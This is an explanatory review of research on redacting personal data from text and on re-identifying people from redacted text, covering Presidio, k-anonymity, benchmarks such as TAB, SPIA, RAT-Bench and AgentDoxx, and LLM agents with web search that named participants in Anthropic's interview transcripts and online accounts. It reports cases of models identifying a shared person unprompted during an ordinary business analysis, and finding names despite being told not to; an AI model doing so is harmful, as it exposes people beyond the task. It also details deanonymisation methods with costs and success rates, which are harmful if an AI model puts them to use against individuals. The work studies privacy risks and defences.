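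Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test on medical notes for *In the Name of Fairness* (2023). They filled 100 note templates with 16 sets of names that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade of popularity. Most of the nine redaction methods had significant performance gaps on most of these dimensions. The methods also had more trouble with names that are ordinary words. Further training on medical text with a wider range of names narrowed the gaps, much as training in the right language did for Baroud and colleagues.

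Both studies changed the names but kept the sentences the same, so the surrounding text can't explain the differences. The studies predate Privacy Filter and the current large language models, so the size of the gaps may have changed. A high average score on a newer benchmark doesn't show that the gaps have closed. RAT-Bench, for instance, can't show whether a redactor misses some ethnic groups' names more often, because Krčo and colleagues drew each person's surname independently of the race in the profile. It also leaves out people with the rarest surnames, because they used only surnames shared by more than 1,000 people in the US census.

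## Can people be identified from facts that are reworded or only implied?

The job description that Presidio left in Dana Whitlock's message is an extreme case because only one person was captain of the grounded ferry. Most facts fit many people and identify someone only when combined with other facts.

### How ordinary facts combine

In a hypothetical town of 40,000 people, half of them female, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 80, each year of birth accounts for about 250 female residents. A redacted letter shows that its author is a woman from this town and gives her exact date of birth. Each of the other 249 women born that year has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing her birthday, so the expected number of other matches is 249/365, or about 0.7. The chance that nobody else matches is (364/365)²⁴⁹, or about 50%.

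Even if somebody else matches, the author is poorly hidden. A reader who listed every matching resident and picked one at random would be right about 72% of the time on average.

| Facts known, besides the town | Other matches expected | Chance that nobody else matches | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, year of birth | 249 | Almost 0 | 0.4% |
| Sex, month and year of birth | 21 | Almost 0 | 5% |
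| Sex, full date of birth | 0.7 | 50% | 72% |
| Sex, full date of birth, a job that 1 person in 100 has | 0.007 | 99% | 99.7% |

The last row assumes that the job is equally common at every age and in both sexes. The job alone would match about 400 people in the town, and Presidio has no default recogniser for it.

Researchers use k-anonymity to measure how well a person is protected from being identified. A person is k-anonymous if k people, including that person, share the facts a reader knows. For example, if a reader knows only a woman's town, sex and year of birth, and 250 people match, she is 250-anonymous. She is 1-anonymous if the reader knows enough that only she matches.

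Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census data to estimate that the combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, could not reproduce the famous 87% figure and instead found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle was not sure why the results differed but suspected the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in bands. This table shows the share of Americans in 2000 whom Golle found to be unique by sex, place and birth date.

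| Birth date known | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Day, month and year | 63.3% | 14.8% |

A rough calculation by the science writer Hayes (2014) also gives 87%, but it assumes that Americans are spread evenly over ZIP codes and birth dates. Most people actually live in the more populous ZIP codes, where they are harder to single out. If two ZIP codes have 9,000 and 1,000 male residents instead of 5,000 each, the share who are unique falls from 87% to 80%.

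How identifying a fact is depends on its value as well as its type. In one Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community, Sweeney found fewer than 12 residents under 65. A birth year shared by hundreds of people elsewhere would nearly identify a younger resident there.

### From a match to a name

To name someone, a reader also needs a list that connects the facts to names. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, sex, birth date and ZIP code of 54,805 voters. Many states were releasing hospital records that left out patients' names but included one or more of their sex, birth date and ZIP code. According to Hayes, Sweeney matched the two kinds of records in 1997 and found the hospital records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, who confirmed that they were his.

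Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University objected that nobody can prove a match is unique without a complete register of the population. A voter list leaves out everyone who hasn't registered, so the only matching voter may not be the patient. This is a fair objection to claims of certainty, but matches can be reliable without a complete register. In a later study that Hayes describes, Sweeney and two colleagues took 579 public profiles from a genetics project, each listing sex, ZIP code and birth date. They matched 130 to a single entry in voter lists, and the project's administrators confirmed at least 121 of the names, or 93%. The other 449 profiles had no unique match, so these lists could identify a much smaller share of people than Golle's 63% might suggest.

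Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, used statistics to address Barth-Jones's problem. Their model uses an incomplete dataset to estimate how often characteristics occur together, and from that the chance that a match with a particular person is correct. The 72% in the town example is a simple version of this estimate. They tested the model on 210 populations, where its scores for predicting who was unique ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They estimated that 15 demographic facts would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

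### One fact in three wordings

Removing an exact birth date greatly improves privacy because the date is so identifying, but whether a redactor can remove it depends on how the writer expresses it.

| Wording | Text | What a date pattern can match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | My date of birth is 03/09/1984 | The whole date |
| Reworded | I was born on the ninth of March, eighty-four | Nothing |
| Implied | I turned forty the day after International Women's Day in 2024 | Nothing |

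A typical date pattern matches digits in a set arrangement, so it misses a date written out in words. A programmer could fix this with a longer pattern, because there are a limited number of ways to write one out.

The sentence "She turned 40 the day after International Women's Day in 2024" implies a birth date without stating it. To work out the date, a reader has to know that International Women's Day is on 8 March, add a day and subtract 40 from 2024. A regex can't do any of this, and a pattern for the names of holidays would flag every mention of Christmas. A name tagger may recognise "2024" as a date and remove it, but the day and month would still be easy to work out.

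In these examples, the original writer chose the wording and was not trying to hide anything. Software can also paraphrase a text to make people harder to identify, which had mixed results in a study described below.

### Which words give a person away?

Most test collections for redaction label fixed categories, such as names and phone numbers. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, started with a person to protect and labelled whatever could reveal that person's identity. To their knowledge, TAB was the first public collection to do this.

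Twelve law students at the University of Oslo spent about 800 hours annotating 1,268 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They marked all the personal information and classified each item as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave. For quasi-identifiers, they considered whether a motivated stranger could learn the fact from public sources, including the web. The judgment itself did not count, because the court publishes it online and anyone could find it by searching for a phrase. In one case, the students masked a doctor's name, year of birth, former employer, specialism, laboratory and town, but left the word "Director".

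The students marked 155,006 mentions. They classed 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63.4% as quasi-identifiers, and left the other third unmasked. A tool that removed only direct identifiers, even if it found all of them, would therefore remove about one in fifteen of the mentions the students thought needed masking.

Pattern-based redactors can catch many quasi-identifiers because these often take recognisable forms. Dates, people and places make up 72% of the quasi-identifiers in TAB, and Presidio looks for all three. The remaining 28% are organisations, personal characteristics such as job titles, codes, amounts and miscellaneous details, and Presidio covers only some of these by default. The students who annotated TAB started with suggestions from spaCy and hand-written rules, a combination similar to Presidio's, and had to add 18% of the mentions themselves.

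The students did not always agree on what to mask. On average, they masked 67.9% of the marked items, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points between students. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because if a birth date and a town identify someone only in combination, removing either one may be enough. TAB therefore keeps each student's choices instead of merging them into one correct answer.

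Pilán and colleagues also proposed a stricter way to calculate recall. An item counts as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it, because a name left unmasked even once can still be read. They report recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, so that many masked dates cannot make up for a missed name.

An invented case about a British researcher called John Doe illustrates the method. Presidio masks the name but not the case number, 12345/67, which both annotators had marked as a direct identifier, so its recall on direct identifiers is 50%. The annotators marked five quasi-identifiers in total, with the date counted twice because both had marked it. Presidio masks the date and the country but leaves "British" and "researcher", so its recall on quasi-identifiers is three out of five, or 60%.

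### What can a reader still infer?

TAB measures whether a tool masked the right words, but a reader may be able to work out a masked fact from the words around it. Researchers do not agree on whether to measure the masking or what a reader can still infer. Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, reviewed 47 papers with privacy metrics for text and found six notions of privacy behind them.

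Staab and colleagues (2024) helped make inference a standard test by showing that a language model can infer personal details about a text's author from context, without having seen anything about that person before. Later researchers used such models to attack redacted text. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* that, in a 2025 follow-up by Staab's team, 66.3% of personal details could still be inferred after a name tagger had masked the text.

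Oh and colleagues extended the attack from the author to everyone the text mentions. Their benchmark, SPIA, contains 144 of the TAB judgments and 531 invented online texts. Human annotators, with some help from a language model, recorded 7,040 facts about 1,712 people, in 15 categories such as age, occupation and family relationship. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the redacted text, lists the people in it and guesses the facts about each. A correct guess counts as 1 and a partly correct one, such as "California" for Los Angeles, as 0.5. The protection rate is the share of facts the model fails to recover.

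One of the redactors was Longformer, a tagger fine-tuned on TAB's masking decisions. It does not use patterns, so its results show what identifying details can survive redaction even when detection is very good.

| Longformer's results | Court judgments | Online texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers fully masked | 99.7% | 87.3% |
| Quasi-identifiers fully masked | 92.3% | 71.6% |
| Facts protected, main person | 38% | 59% |
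| Facts protected, everyone | 33% | 60% |

Longformer masked more in the judgments than in the online texts but protected fewer facts. The judgments are about 15 times as long and give the attacker far more context. Longformer had also learned to protect only the person who brought the case, which may explain some of the leakage about witnesses and officials. But the attacker could still recover 62% of the facts about that person.

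These figures do not mean that a reader could name two-thirds of the people. Every fact has the same weight, so a correct guess at someone's sex counts against a redactor as much as a revealed name. TAB's annotators left pronouns unmarked, and "he" or "she" is enough to reveal sex. The judgments have an average of 5.7 recorded facts per person, so revealing sex alone could account for about 17 percentage points of the loss. The judgments are also public, so Claude may have seen some of them in training and recalled details instead of inferring them. The ranking of redactors hardly changed when Oh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker.

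They also tested paraphrasing software as a defence. Rewording does little to hide personal facts if the meaning stays the same, and GPT-4.1's paraphrases of the judgments protected only 14% of the facts. Paraphrasing with Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, protected 68%, but its versions had the lowest score of all for readability and faithfulness to the original.

Another method rewrites a text repeatedly to stop an attacker from inferring personal facts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this method to shield the person who brought the case, it protected 47% of the facts about that person but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the judgment. Similarly, a company that redacts a complaint to protect the customer could leave the customer's neighbour or doctor exposed.

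### How RAT-Bench turns facts into risk

SPIA counts the facts that survive, but some facts narrow the search far more than others. RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London released in February 2026, estimates whether the surviving facts are enough to single someone out. An earlier section described its test in Spanish and Chinese. The main test, in English, works like this:

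1. The software picks five of nine facts at random: state of residence, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship.
2. It selects an anonymous record from US census survey data in which those five facts are rare in combination. The chance of identifying the person correctly from all five must be above 90%. The survey gives only an age, so the software invents the day and month of birth.
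3. It adds one made-up direct identifier, such as a name, email address or phone number. For home addresses, it uses those of restaurants so as not to expose real households.
4. GPT-4.1 writes a conversation that reveals the chosen details. The setting is a medical appointment, a chat with an AI assistant or an online meeting.
5. A tool redacts the conversation, and GPT-4.1 tries to recover each detail from what is left.

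Krčo and colleagues set a person's risk of re-identification at 100% if the attacker recovers a direct identifier. Otherwise, they use Rocher's method to estimate the chance of picking out the right person in the US population from the facts the attacker guessed correctly. They count the person as re-identified if the risk is above 20%. That threshold corresponds to 5-anonymity, the UK's standard for releasing health data. It is fairly lenient, since a United Nations humanitarian office accepts a risk of no more than 5%.

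The benchmark has three versions of the conversations. In the plain version, a speaker might say "I am divorced". In the non-standard version, this could become "I'm not married any more", and in the implied version, "Things shifted after Amy and I split up". The non-standard version also disguises direct identifiers, for example by writing a phone number in words. The implied version has no direct identifiers.

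### What RAT-Bench found

The table shows the share of people re-identified in each version, based on 100 census records. Krčo and colleagues instructed the language models GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama to redact using a prompt published by Anthropic. The other tools use name taggers, and several also use patterns.

| Redactor | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
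| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 72% | 21% |

With 100 records, the 95% confidence intervals for Presidio are roughly 32% to 51% for plain text and 68% to 84% for non-standard text, so the rise is real. The fall from 32% to 30% on implied facts is too small to distinguish from no effect. Text redacted by UniNER or Gemini has higher rates than unredacted text, but this is presumably noise, since removing words should not make a person easier to identify.

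The rates for implied facts are low mainly because the attacker often failed to work out the facts even when nothing was redacted, and because these conversations contain no direct identifiers. Presidio added almost no protection. The low rates therefore do not mean that implied facts are safe.

Presidio's failures have different causes in the plain and non-standard versions. In plain text, most of the risk comes from ordinary facts. The tools rarely blocked more than 20% of the facts of any type, except date of birth and, for some tools, state and race. Presidio also left in some direct identifiers that it has no recogniser for. In one New York address, it removed the city but kept the street number, street and ZIP code.

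In non-standard text, most of the risk that remains after Presidio comes from direct identifiers. The jump from 41% to 77% is therefore mainly evidence about altered formats, such as an email address with "at" and "dot" spelled out, and is weaker evidence about reworded facts. A variant with no direct identifiers tests those facts better. When each text contained nine plainly worded facts, 60% of people were still re-identifiable after Presidio, entirely through details such as occupation, education and marital status.

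Deleting a revealing word does not always hide the fact. In the implied version, one widow says her husband "passed away two winters ago". Llama deleted "husband" but left the words about the death, and the attacker still worked out her marital status.

### Do language models cope better with unusual wording?

Krčo and colleagues found that re-identification after redaction by GPT-4.1 rose from 26% to 58%. This rise of 32 percentage points was close to Presidio's 36 and larger than the rises for Azure, Textwash and GLiNER. These results do not support their conclusion that redactors built on language models are generally more robust than those built on name taggers, "maintaining equal performance for hard identifiers".

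GPT-4.1 misses some disguised direct identifiers as well as ordinary facts. Krčo and colleagues report near-perfect recall on direct identifiers for some language models, but in a separate test with three disguised direct identifiers per text, the re-identification rate after GPT-4.1 redaction was 60%. If its misses were independent, it missed about a quarter of the identifiers. One of its failures was a phone number that began "five zero three, eight two six".

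More detailed instructions lowered re-identification but did not remove the gap between plain and non-standard text. In a test on 50 records, the researchers listed all 15 types of detail in GPT-4.1's prompt. Re-identification fell from 30% to 14% on plain text and from 56% to 42% on non-standard text.

A Malaysian version of the benchmark gives more support to the researchers' conclusion. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) uses local census-type records and identifier formats, with conversations in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia. Two redactors built on language models cut re-identification to 23–29% across plain and non-standard text. The doubling seen with GPT-4.1 in the American test is therefore not inevitable, although differences in the conversations could also explain the gap.

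Azure's lead and GLiNER's poor score on plain text may both be partly due to how the researchers ran the tools. In Azure's sample output, "know" has become "k\*\*\*" and "honestly" has become "h\*\*\*stly". Azure probably flagged "now" and "one", and the test software then seems to have replaced those letters everywhere. The same step would remove every repetition of a name that Azure had caught only once. The software apparently didn't do this for GLiNER, since the first "John Barker" is removed from one text but the second remains. In another sample, GLiNER's redactions stop less than halfway through the conversation, which suggests that it processed only the first part.

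### Who is at risk, and from what attacker?

RAT-Bench deliberately selects people with rare combinations of facts, so the 41% for Presidio is not an estimate for ordinary users. In a state of six million people whose ages are evenly spread, knowing someone's sex and exact birth date leaves about 100 candidates, a risk of around 1%. The same person would become easy to single out if the text also mentioned an occupation that only one in 1,000 people has. For most people, the risk therefore depends heavily on whether a text contains one or two unusual details, and redactors often leave occupation in.

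The rule for direct identifiers can overstate the risk too. A single surviving name counts as full re-identification, but many names are common, and Hayes notes that dozens of people are called Brian Hayes. A payment card number identifies its holder only to someone with access to the right records. The strict matching rule can understate the risk, because the attacker gets no credit for an incomplete number, even though its last few digits may identify the holder to someone who already has a customer list.

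The estimate for ordinary facts assumes that an attacker could check them against the whole US population. No public register lists every American's occupation, education and marital status, so Barth-Jones's objection also applies here. But colleagues and relatives don't need a register, because they already know many of these facts about the people around them.

The conversations are invented, and some details are implausible. In one sample, a patient born on 26 November 2025 tells the doctor about homework and acne. The implied version sometimes includes a place name that a tagger can find, as when a student from Minnesota mentions the Minneapolis sculpture garden. GPT-4.1 also wrote the texts that it later attacked, and it may be better at spotting its own hints than those in real people's messages.

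GPT-4.1 is also an old model by the standards of late 2026. Krčo and colleagues tried newer GPT models as attackers, but models such as GPT-5 often refused to guess personal details. A more capable model that did not refuse would probably recover more of the implied facts than GPT-4.1 did. Presidio left nearly all of those facts in the text, so a more capable attacker would increase the risk from the same redacted text.

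## Can AI agents with web search name people in redacted text?

RAT-Bench estimates how likely the facts left in a text are to single someone out, but its attacker never has to find that person. An AI agent with web search can try to, using a language model that runs searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next. Such agents matter most for contextual identifiers. For example, a stranger who had never heard of the ferry accident in Dana Whitlock's message would no longer have to go through the local newspapers to learn the captain's name.

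### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had talked to 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists, for 10 to 15 minutes each. According to Anthropic (2025), all participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts.

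Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, found her first matches within a day. She used a widely available language model with web search and concentrated on the 24 scientists who mentioned at least one publication. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes matching six of the 24 to specific publications. The model had marked seven matches as very high confidence, but Li checked them by hand and rejected one because the project in that interview was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

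A matched publication does not always identify a single person. Some of the six were theses, which have one author, but a paper with five authors can leave five candidates.

The interviews made matching easier because the AI interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, then asked for more detail. Few papers share the same method, research problem and timeline, and papers are public and easy to search.

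Other researchers soon got similar results. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran an agent on transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The agent named 11 people, and the team accepted nine of the names, rejecting two because the transcript contradicted the named person's public academic profile. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed the identities of six scientists. Readers can't tell whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither team published names.

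Scientists who discuss their publications are an easy target, so the result for the whole collection is more informative. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 participants. Their first pass gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but 60 of these answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to a business. After they reran those 60, the model had named a person for 72 transcripts. They repeated the search up to four times for each and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. Forty-two matches passed this check, and one more from a different method brought the total to 43, or 3.4% of the participants.

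All these counts depend on the researchers' judgement, because there is no public list of participants to check them against. Repeating a search removes answers that change between runs, but a model can still make the same mistake four times.

When Li reported her findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Participants could easily have taken this to mean that nobody could identify them. Anthropic clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description, but had taken no further action by early January 2026. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses, in line with participants' choices.

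### Online accounts

Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses. The summaries still contained employers and other institutions, demographic details and the names of people the user knew. An agent with web search then named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

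Presidio would probably have removed many of the personal and place names in those summaries, so 67% is not an estimate of how well an agent can name people in text that Presidio has redacted.

In three larger tests, the attacker had to match each person to one of a fixed set of candidate accounts instead of searching the web. The table shows how many people it matched when the team set it to skip enough people that about 99% of its answers would be correct.

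| Task | People to match | Candidates | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% |
| One user's earlier and later Reddit comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third |
| One user's comments in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |

An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, matched 0.1% of the LinkedIn profiles. It needs data in fixed fields, such as city and employer, whereas a language model can work from ordinary posts.

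The film test also shows that users who write more are easier to match. When the team allowed one answer in ten to be wrong, the attacker matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of comments, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A reader commented under the team's online summary, also called *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, that people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker would find. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other accounts, because an average profile would not make a careful attacker guess wrongly more often.

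Even if that is right, an attacker's answers become less reliable when few people can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula, here with simpler symbols:

`precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)`

An attacker's precision, the share of its answers that are correct, depends on how many people have a match to find. Suppose the attacker correctly matches 50% of the people who have a match, names the wrong person for 2% of them, and names someone for 1% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, precision is 96%. If only 3.4% of people have one, as in Wen and Li's count for the Anthropic interviews, precision is 62%. If one person in 1,000 has one, precision is about 5%, and the rest of the answers name people who have nothing to do with the text.

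An attacker can reduce these errors by answering only when the evidence is strongest. For the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of those matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx because the Anthropic transcripts have no answer key for checking whether an agent named the right person. They chose 822 people from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and take questions. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, collected facts from web pages these people had linked to, then wrote an invented interview with each of them about AI at work. Two other models and human reviewers looked for direct identifiers that had slipped through, and the team removed all personal names. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real Anthropic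 ones were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Wen and Li then asked 15 model configurations (models with particular settings, such as with or without web search) to name each interviewee. The five best configurations, which used models from four companies, each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use.

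An interview counted as identified if any name the model offered was correct, so a model could succeed by listing several people. The name-matching rule was also generous, requiring a score of only 0.80 on a standard measure of name similarity, on which "Maria Perez" and "Maria Lopez" score 0.93. The loose matching probably had little effect, because a wrongly identified person would share a first name with the right one only by chance.

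The six strongest configurations with search got only 18–45% of their names right, but this rose to 89–97% for names the models marked as high or very high confidence. An attacker working through a large collection could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

### Search and memory

Without searching, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15–28% of the interviewees, while GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified 2.8%. Wen and Li blocked search results from r/IAmA, but the models may have seen those Reddit posts in training.

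Even with search available, models often relied on memory. In 22.4% of the interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the correct name before any result could have suggested it, and used the results to confirm its guess. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after reading it in the results. When Wen and Li reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second.

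Finding the right page was the hardest part. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91.2% of the time, but the best configuration found the name for only 53.3% of interviewees. More effort helped little among the five best configurations, whose average time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds.

Failed attempts can also do harm, because a reader who trusts a wrong name would attribute the interview to someone who never gave it. When the correct name was in the results but the model chose a different answer, it named another specific person in 81.6% of cases.

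### Does Presidio or paraphrasing help?

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations as attackers. In one, they ran Presidio on the text. In another, they also had software paraphrase Presidio's output. In a third, a language model replaced true details with plausible false ones. The table shows the percentage of interviewees that some of the attackers identified.

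| Attacker | Untreated | Presidio | Presidio and paraphrase | False details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 85.3 | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2 | 81.1 | 62.9 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, most reasoning | 95.1 | 79.0 | 65.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | 11.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Mean of all 12 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 45.9 | 34.2 |

Presidio lowered mean accuracy by only 13 percentage points because it found little to remove. It changed 0.42% of the characters, or about 25 in a 6,000-character transcript. The details that identified people were mostly ordinary phrases that Presidio has no recogniser for, such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it lasted.

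Wen and Li report that 85.3% of the interviewees were still identified by at least one of the 12 attackers after redaction with Presidio. The true figure is probably higher, because Kimi K3 alone identified 85.3%, and the two figures can be equal only if the other 11 attackers identified no one that Kimi K3 missed.

The test shows how well a defence protects people who are already exposed, so its percentages do not apply to people in general. The 143 interviews came only from those in which at least one of the 12 attackers had already identified the interviewee, which is why mean accuracy before treatment was 75.1% when the best configurations reached only 48% on the full set. Every interviewee also has a public profile, and the interviews were written from web pages that a search could find. The team had already removed names, so the test does not show how much Presidio protects people in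 raw text, where it would have more to find.

Paraphrasing lowered mean accuracy by another 16 points, a larger benefit than one might expect from SPIA's results for GPT-4.1's paraphrases. A paraphrase can make a page harder to find by removing distinctive wording, even if a reader can still infer the same facts. But Wen and Li's version changed only 1.5% of the original characters, so a more thorough rewrite might protect people better or damage the text more.

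Replacing true details with false ones worked best of the three, although it changed only 0.85% of the characters. Where a tool makes changes therefore matters more than how much text it changes. The language model in this test knew which words to look for because it had a list of the facts behind each interview. A company redacting its customers' messages has no such list. The method also makes the text untrue, and some attackers still named the right person after noticing that a false detail contradicted the other evidence and treating it as a transcription error.

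Wen and Li also tried instructing the attacking models not to identify anyone. Mean accuracy fell to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it in its search results. An attacker who controls the model can leave the instruction out.

The same research group tested Presidio on real interviews in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026). They selected 53 of the Anthropic transcripts in which an earlier attack had identified the interviewee or a small group, such as a paper's authors. After Presidio redacted the transcripts, three attackers identified 26, 27 and 40 of the 53. After a language model rewrote the transcripts once, with a short instruction, the attackers identified between 11 and 18. With a longer instruction that also told the model what to preserve, they identified between 23 and 33. The group's own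 method, which was designed for this kind of attacker and is covered in a later section, did better.

The main comparison has no results for the same attackers on untreated transcripts. Search results vary between runs, so the attackers might have failed to identify some of the 53 even without Presidio.

### What the attacker can look up

Ko and colleagues tested an agent with web search on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They left out histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent produced names that the team could corroborate for 10 of the 40. That is a high rate, but the team had picked histories rich in clues.

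The same study found that a model may identify someone without being asked to. In one test, the researchers gave models two tables with exactly one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0–25%. The tables were invented and had ten records each, so the rates are weak evidence about long texts, but they show that a company could accidentally expose people while analysing redacted data.

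In tests on court judgments, the attacker's sources made a large difference. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used a small language model to fill in the gaps in 127 masked judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. The model had access to a collection of documents but not to web search. The ranges below cover several versions of the attack.

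| Documents available | Direct identifiers recovered | Quasi-identifiers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Court summaries, legal reports and invented articles about the cases | 5–8% | 11–16% |
| The same documents and the original judgments | 67–82% | 34–55% |

Charpentier and Lison call the second row a worst case, but it is also realistic for these judgments because the originals are online. If only the company has the original of a private complaint, an outsider has to rely on whatever else the customer has made public. The model had only about four billion parameters, very few by current standards, so a stronger one would probably recover more from the same documents.

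### People with little public trace

The Anthropic interviews provide the best evidence that many people are hard to find. Wen and Li could not confirm a match for 96.6% of the 1,250 participants, even though the interviewer had asked participants about their work in detail. They confirmed matches at a higher rate for scientists than for the other two groups, and for only three of the 125 people in creative professions. Scientists' work appears in searchable publications, while an office assistant's work may leave nothing that a search engine can find.

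Ko and colleagues also had little success identifying people from ordinary chatbot conversations. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, they selected 30 conversations with private content and masked the names, email addresses and file paths. An agent that could combine clues from all 30 named one person, a member of the researchers' own group. The researchers could check this name against a list of at most 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people. The team did not know how many people had written the conversations, so the result does not show what share of users can be identified.

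Lermen and colleagues describe a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Even the best language models in that study struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles.

Some people with public profiles are much easier to identify than others. Counting only confident answers, the AgentDoxx configurations identified an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, research area and publications together point to one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits. The interviews may also explain part of the gap, since interviews with actors contained only 25% of the known facts about them, compared with 44% for journalists.

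A colleague or an employer might still recognize someone whom a web search fails to identify. The risk can also grow after the redacted text is published, because nobody can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. Li notes that some of the scientists described work still in progress or under review, so their transcripts may become identifiable when the papers come out.

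## What personal data remains in datasets redacted before release?

Unlike benchmarks, real datasets have no labels marking the personal data in them. An auditor usually runs a second detector over the redacted text and reads some of what it flags. This can prove that personal data got through, but it undercounts because it leaves out anything both detectors missed.

Auditors have found three kinds of leftover personal data: identifiers the redactor should have caught, types of data nobody set it to catch, and disclosures that contain no identifier. In a message like Dana Whitlock's, these might be an email address with "at" and "dot" spelled out, a password, and the job description.

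### Identifiers missed in chatbot logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations, and published just over a million of those conversations. They used Presidio, spaCy and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, payment card numbers, web addresses and other personal data in ten languages. The conversations cover at least 68 languages, but at most 15% of the exchanges were in languages other than those ten.

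In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran Azure's detector on 5,000 of the English conversations, each from a different IP address. It flagged personal data in over 70% of them, but far fewer are likely to expose anyone. Most of the flags were names of people and organisations. An organisation's name is not usually personal data, and many users had asked for stories, whose characters may be invented. A reader often can't tell whether a name is real. For example, someone who asks for an erotic story about a neighbour may have given the neighbour's real name.

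The rarer types are better evidence, because Mireshghallah and colleagues read the flagged email, street and IP addresses and found that almost all the labels were correct and that many of the details belonged to real people. They attribute the misses to Presidio's reliance on rules, especially when data is badly formatted. That could explain a missed email address but not a missed name, since Presidio mainly used spaCy rather than rules to find names.

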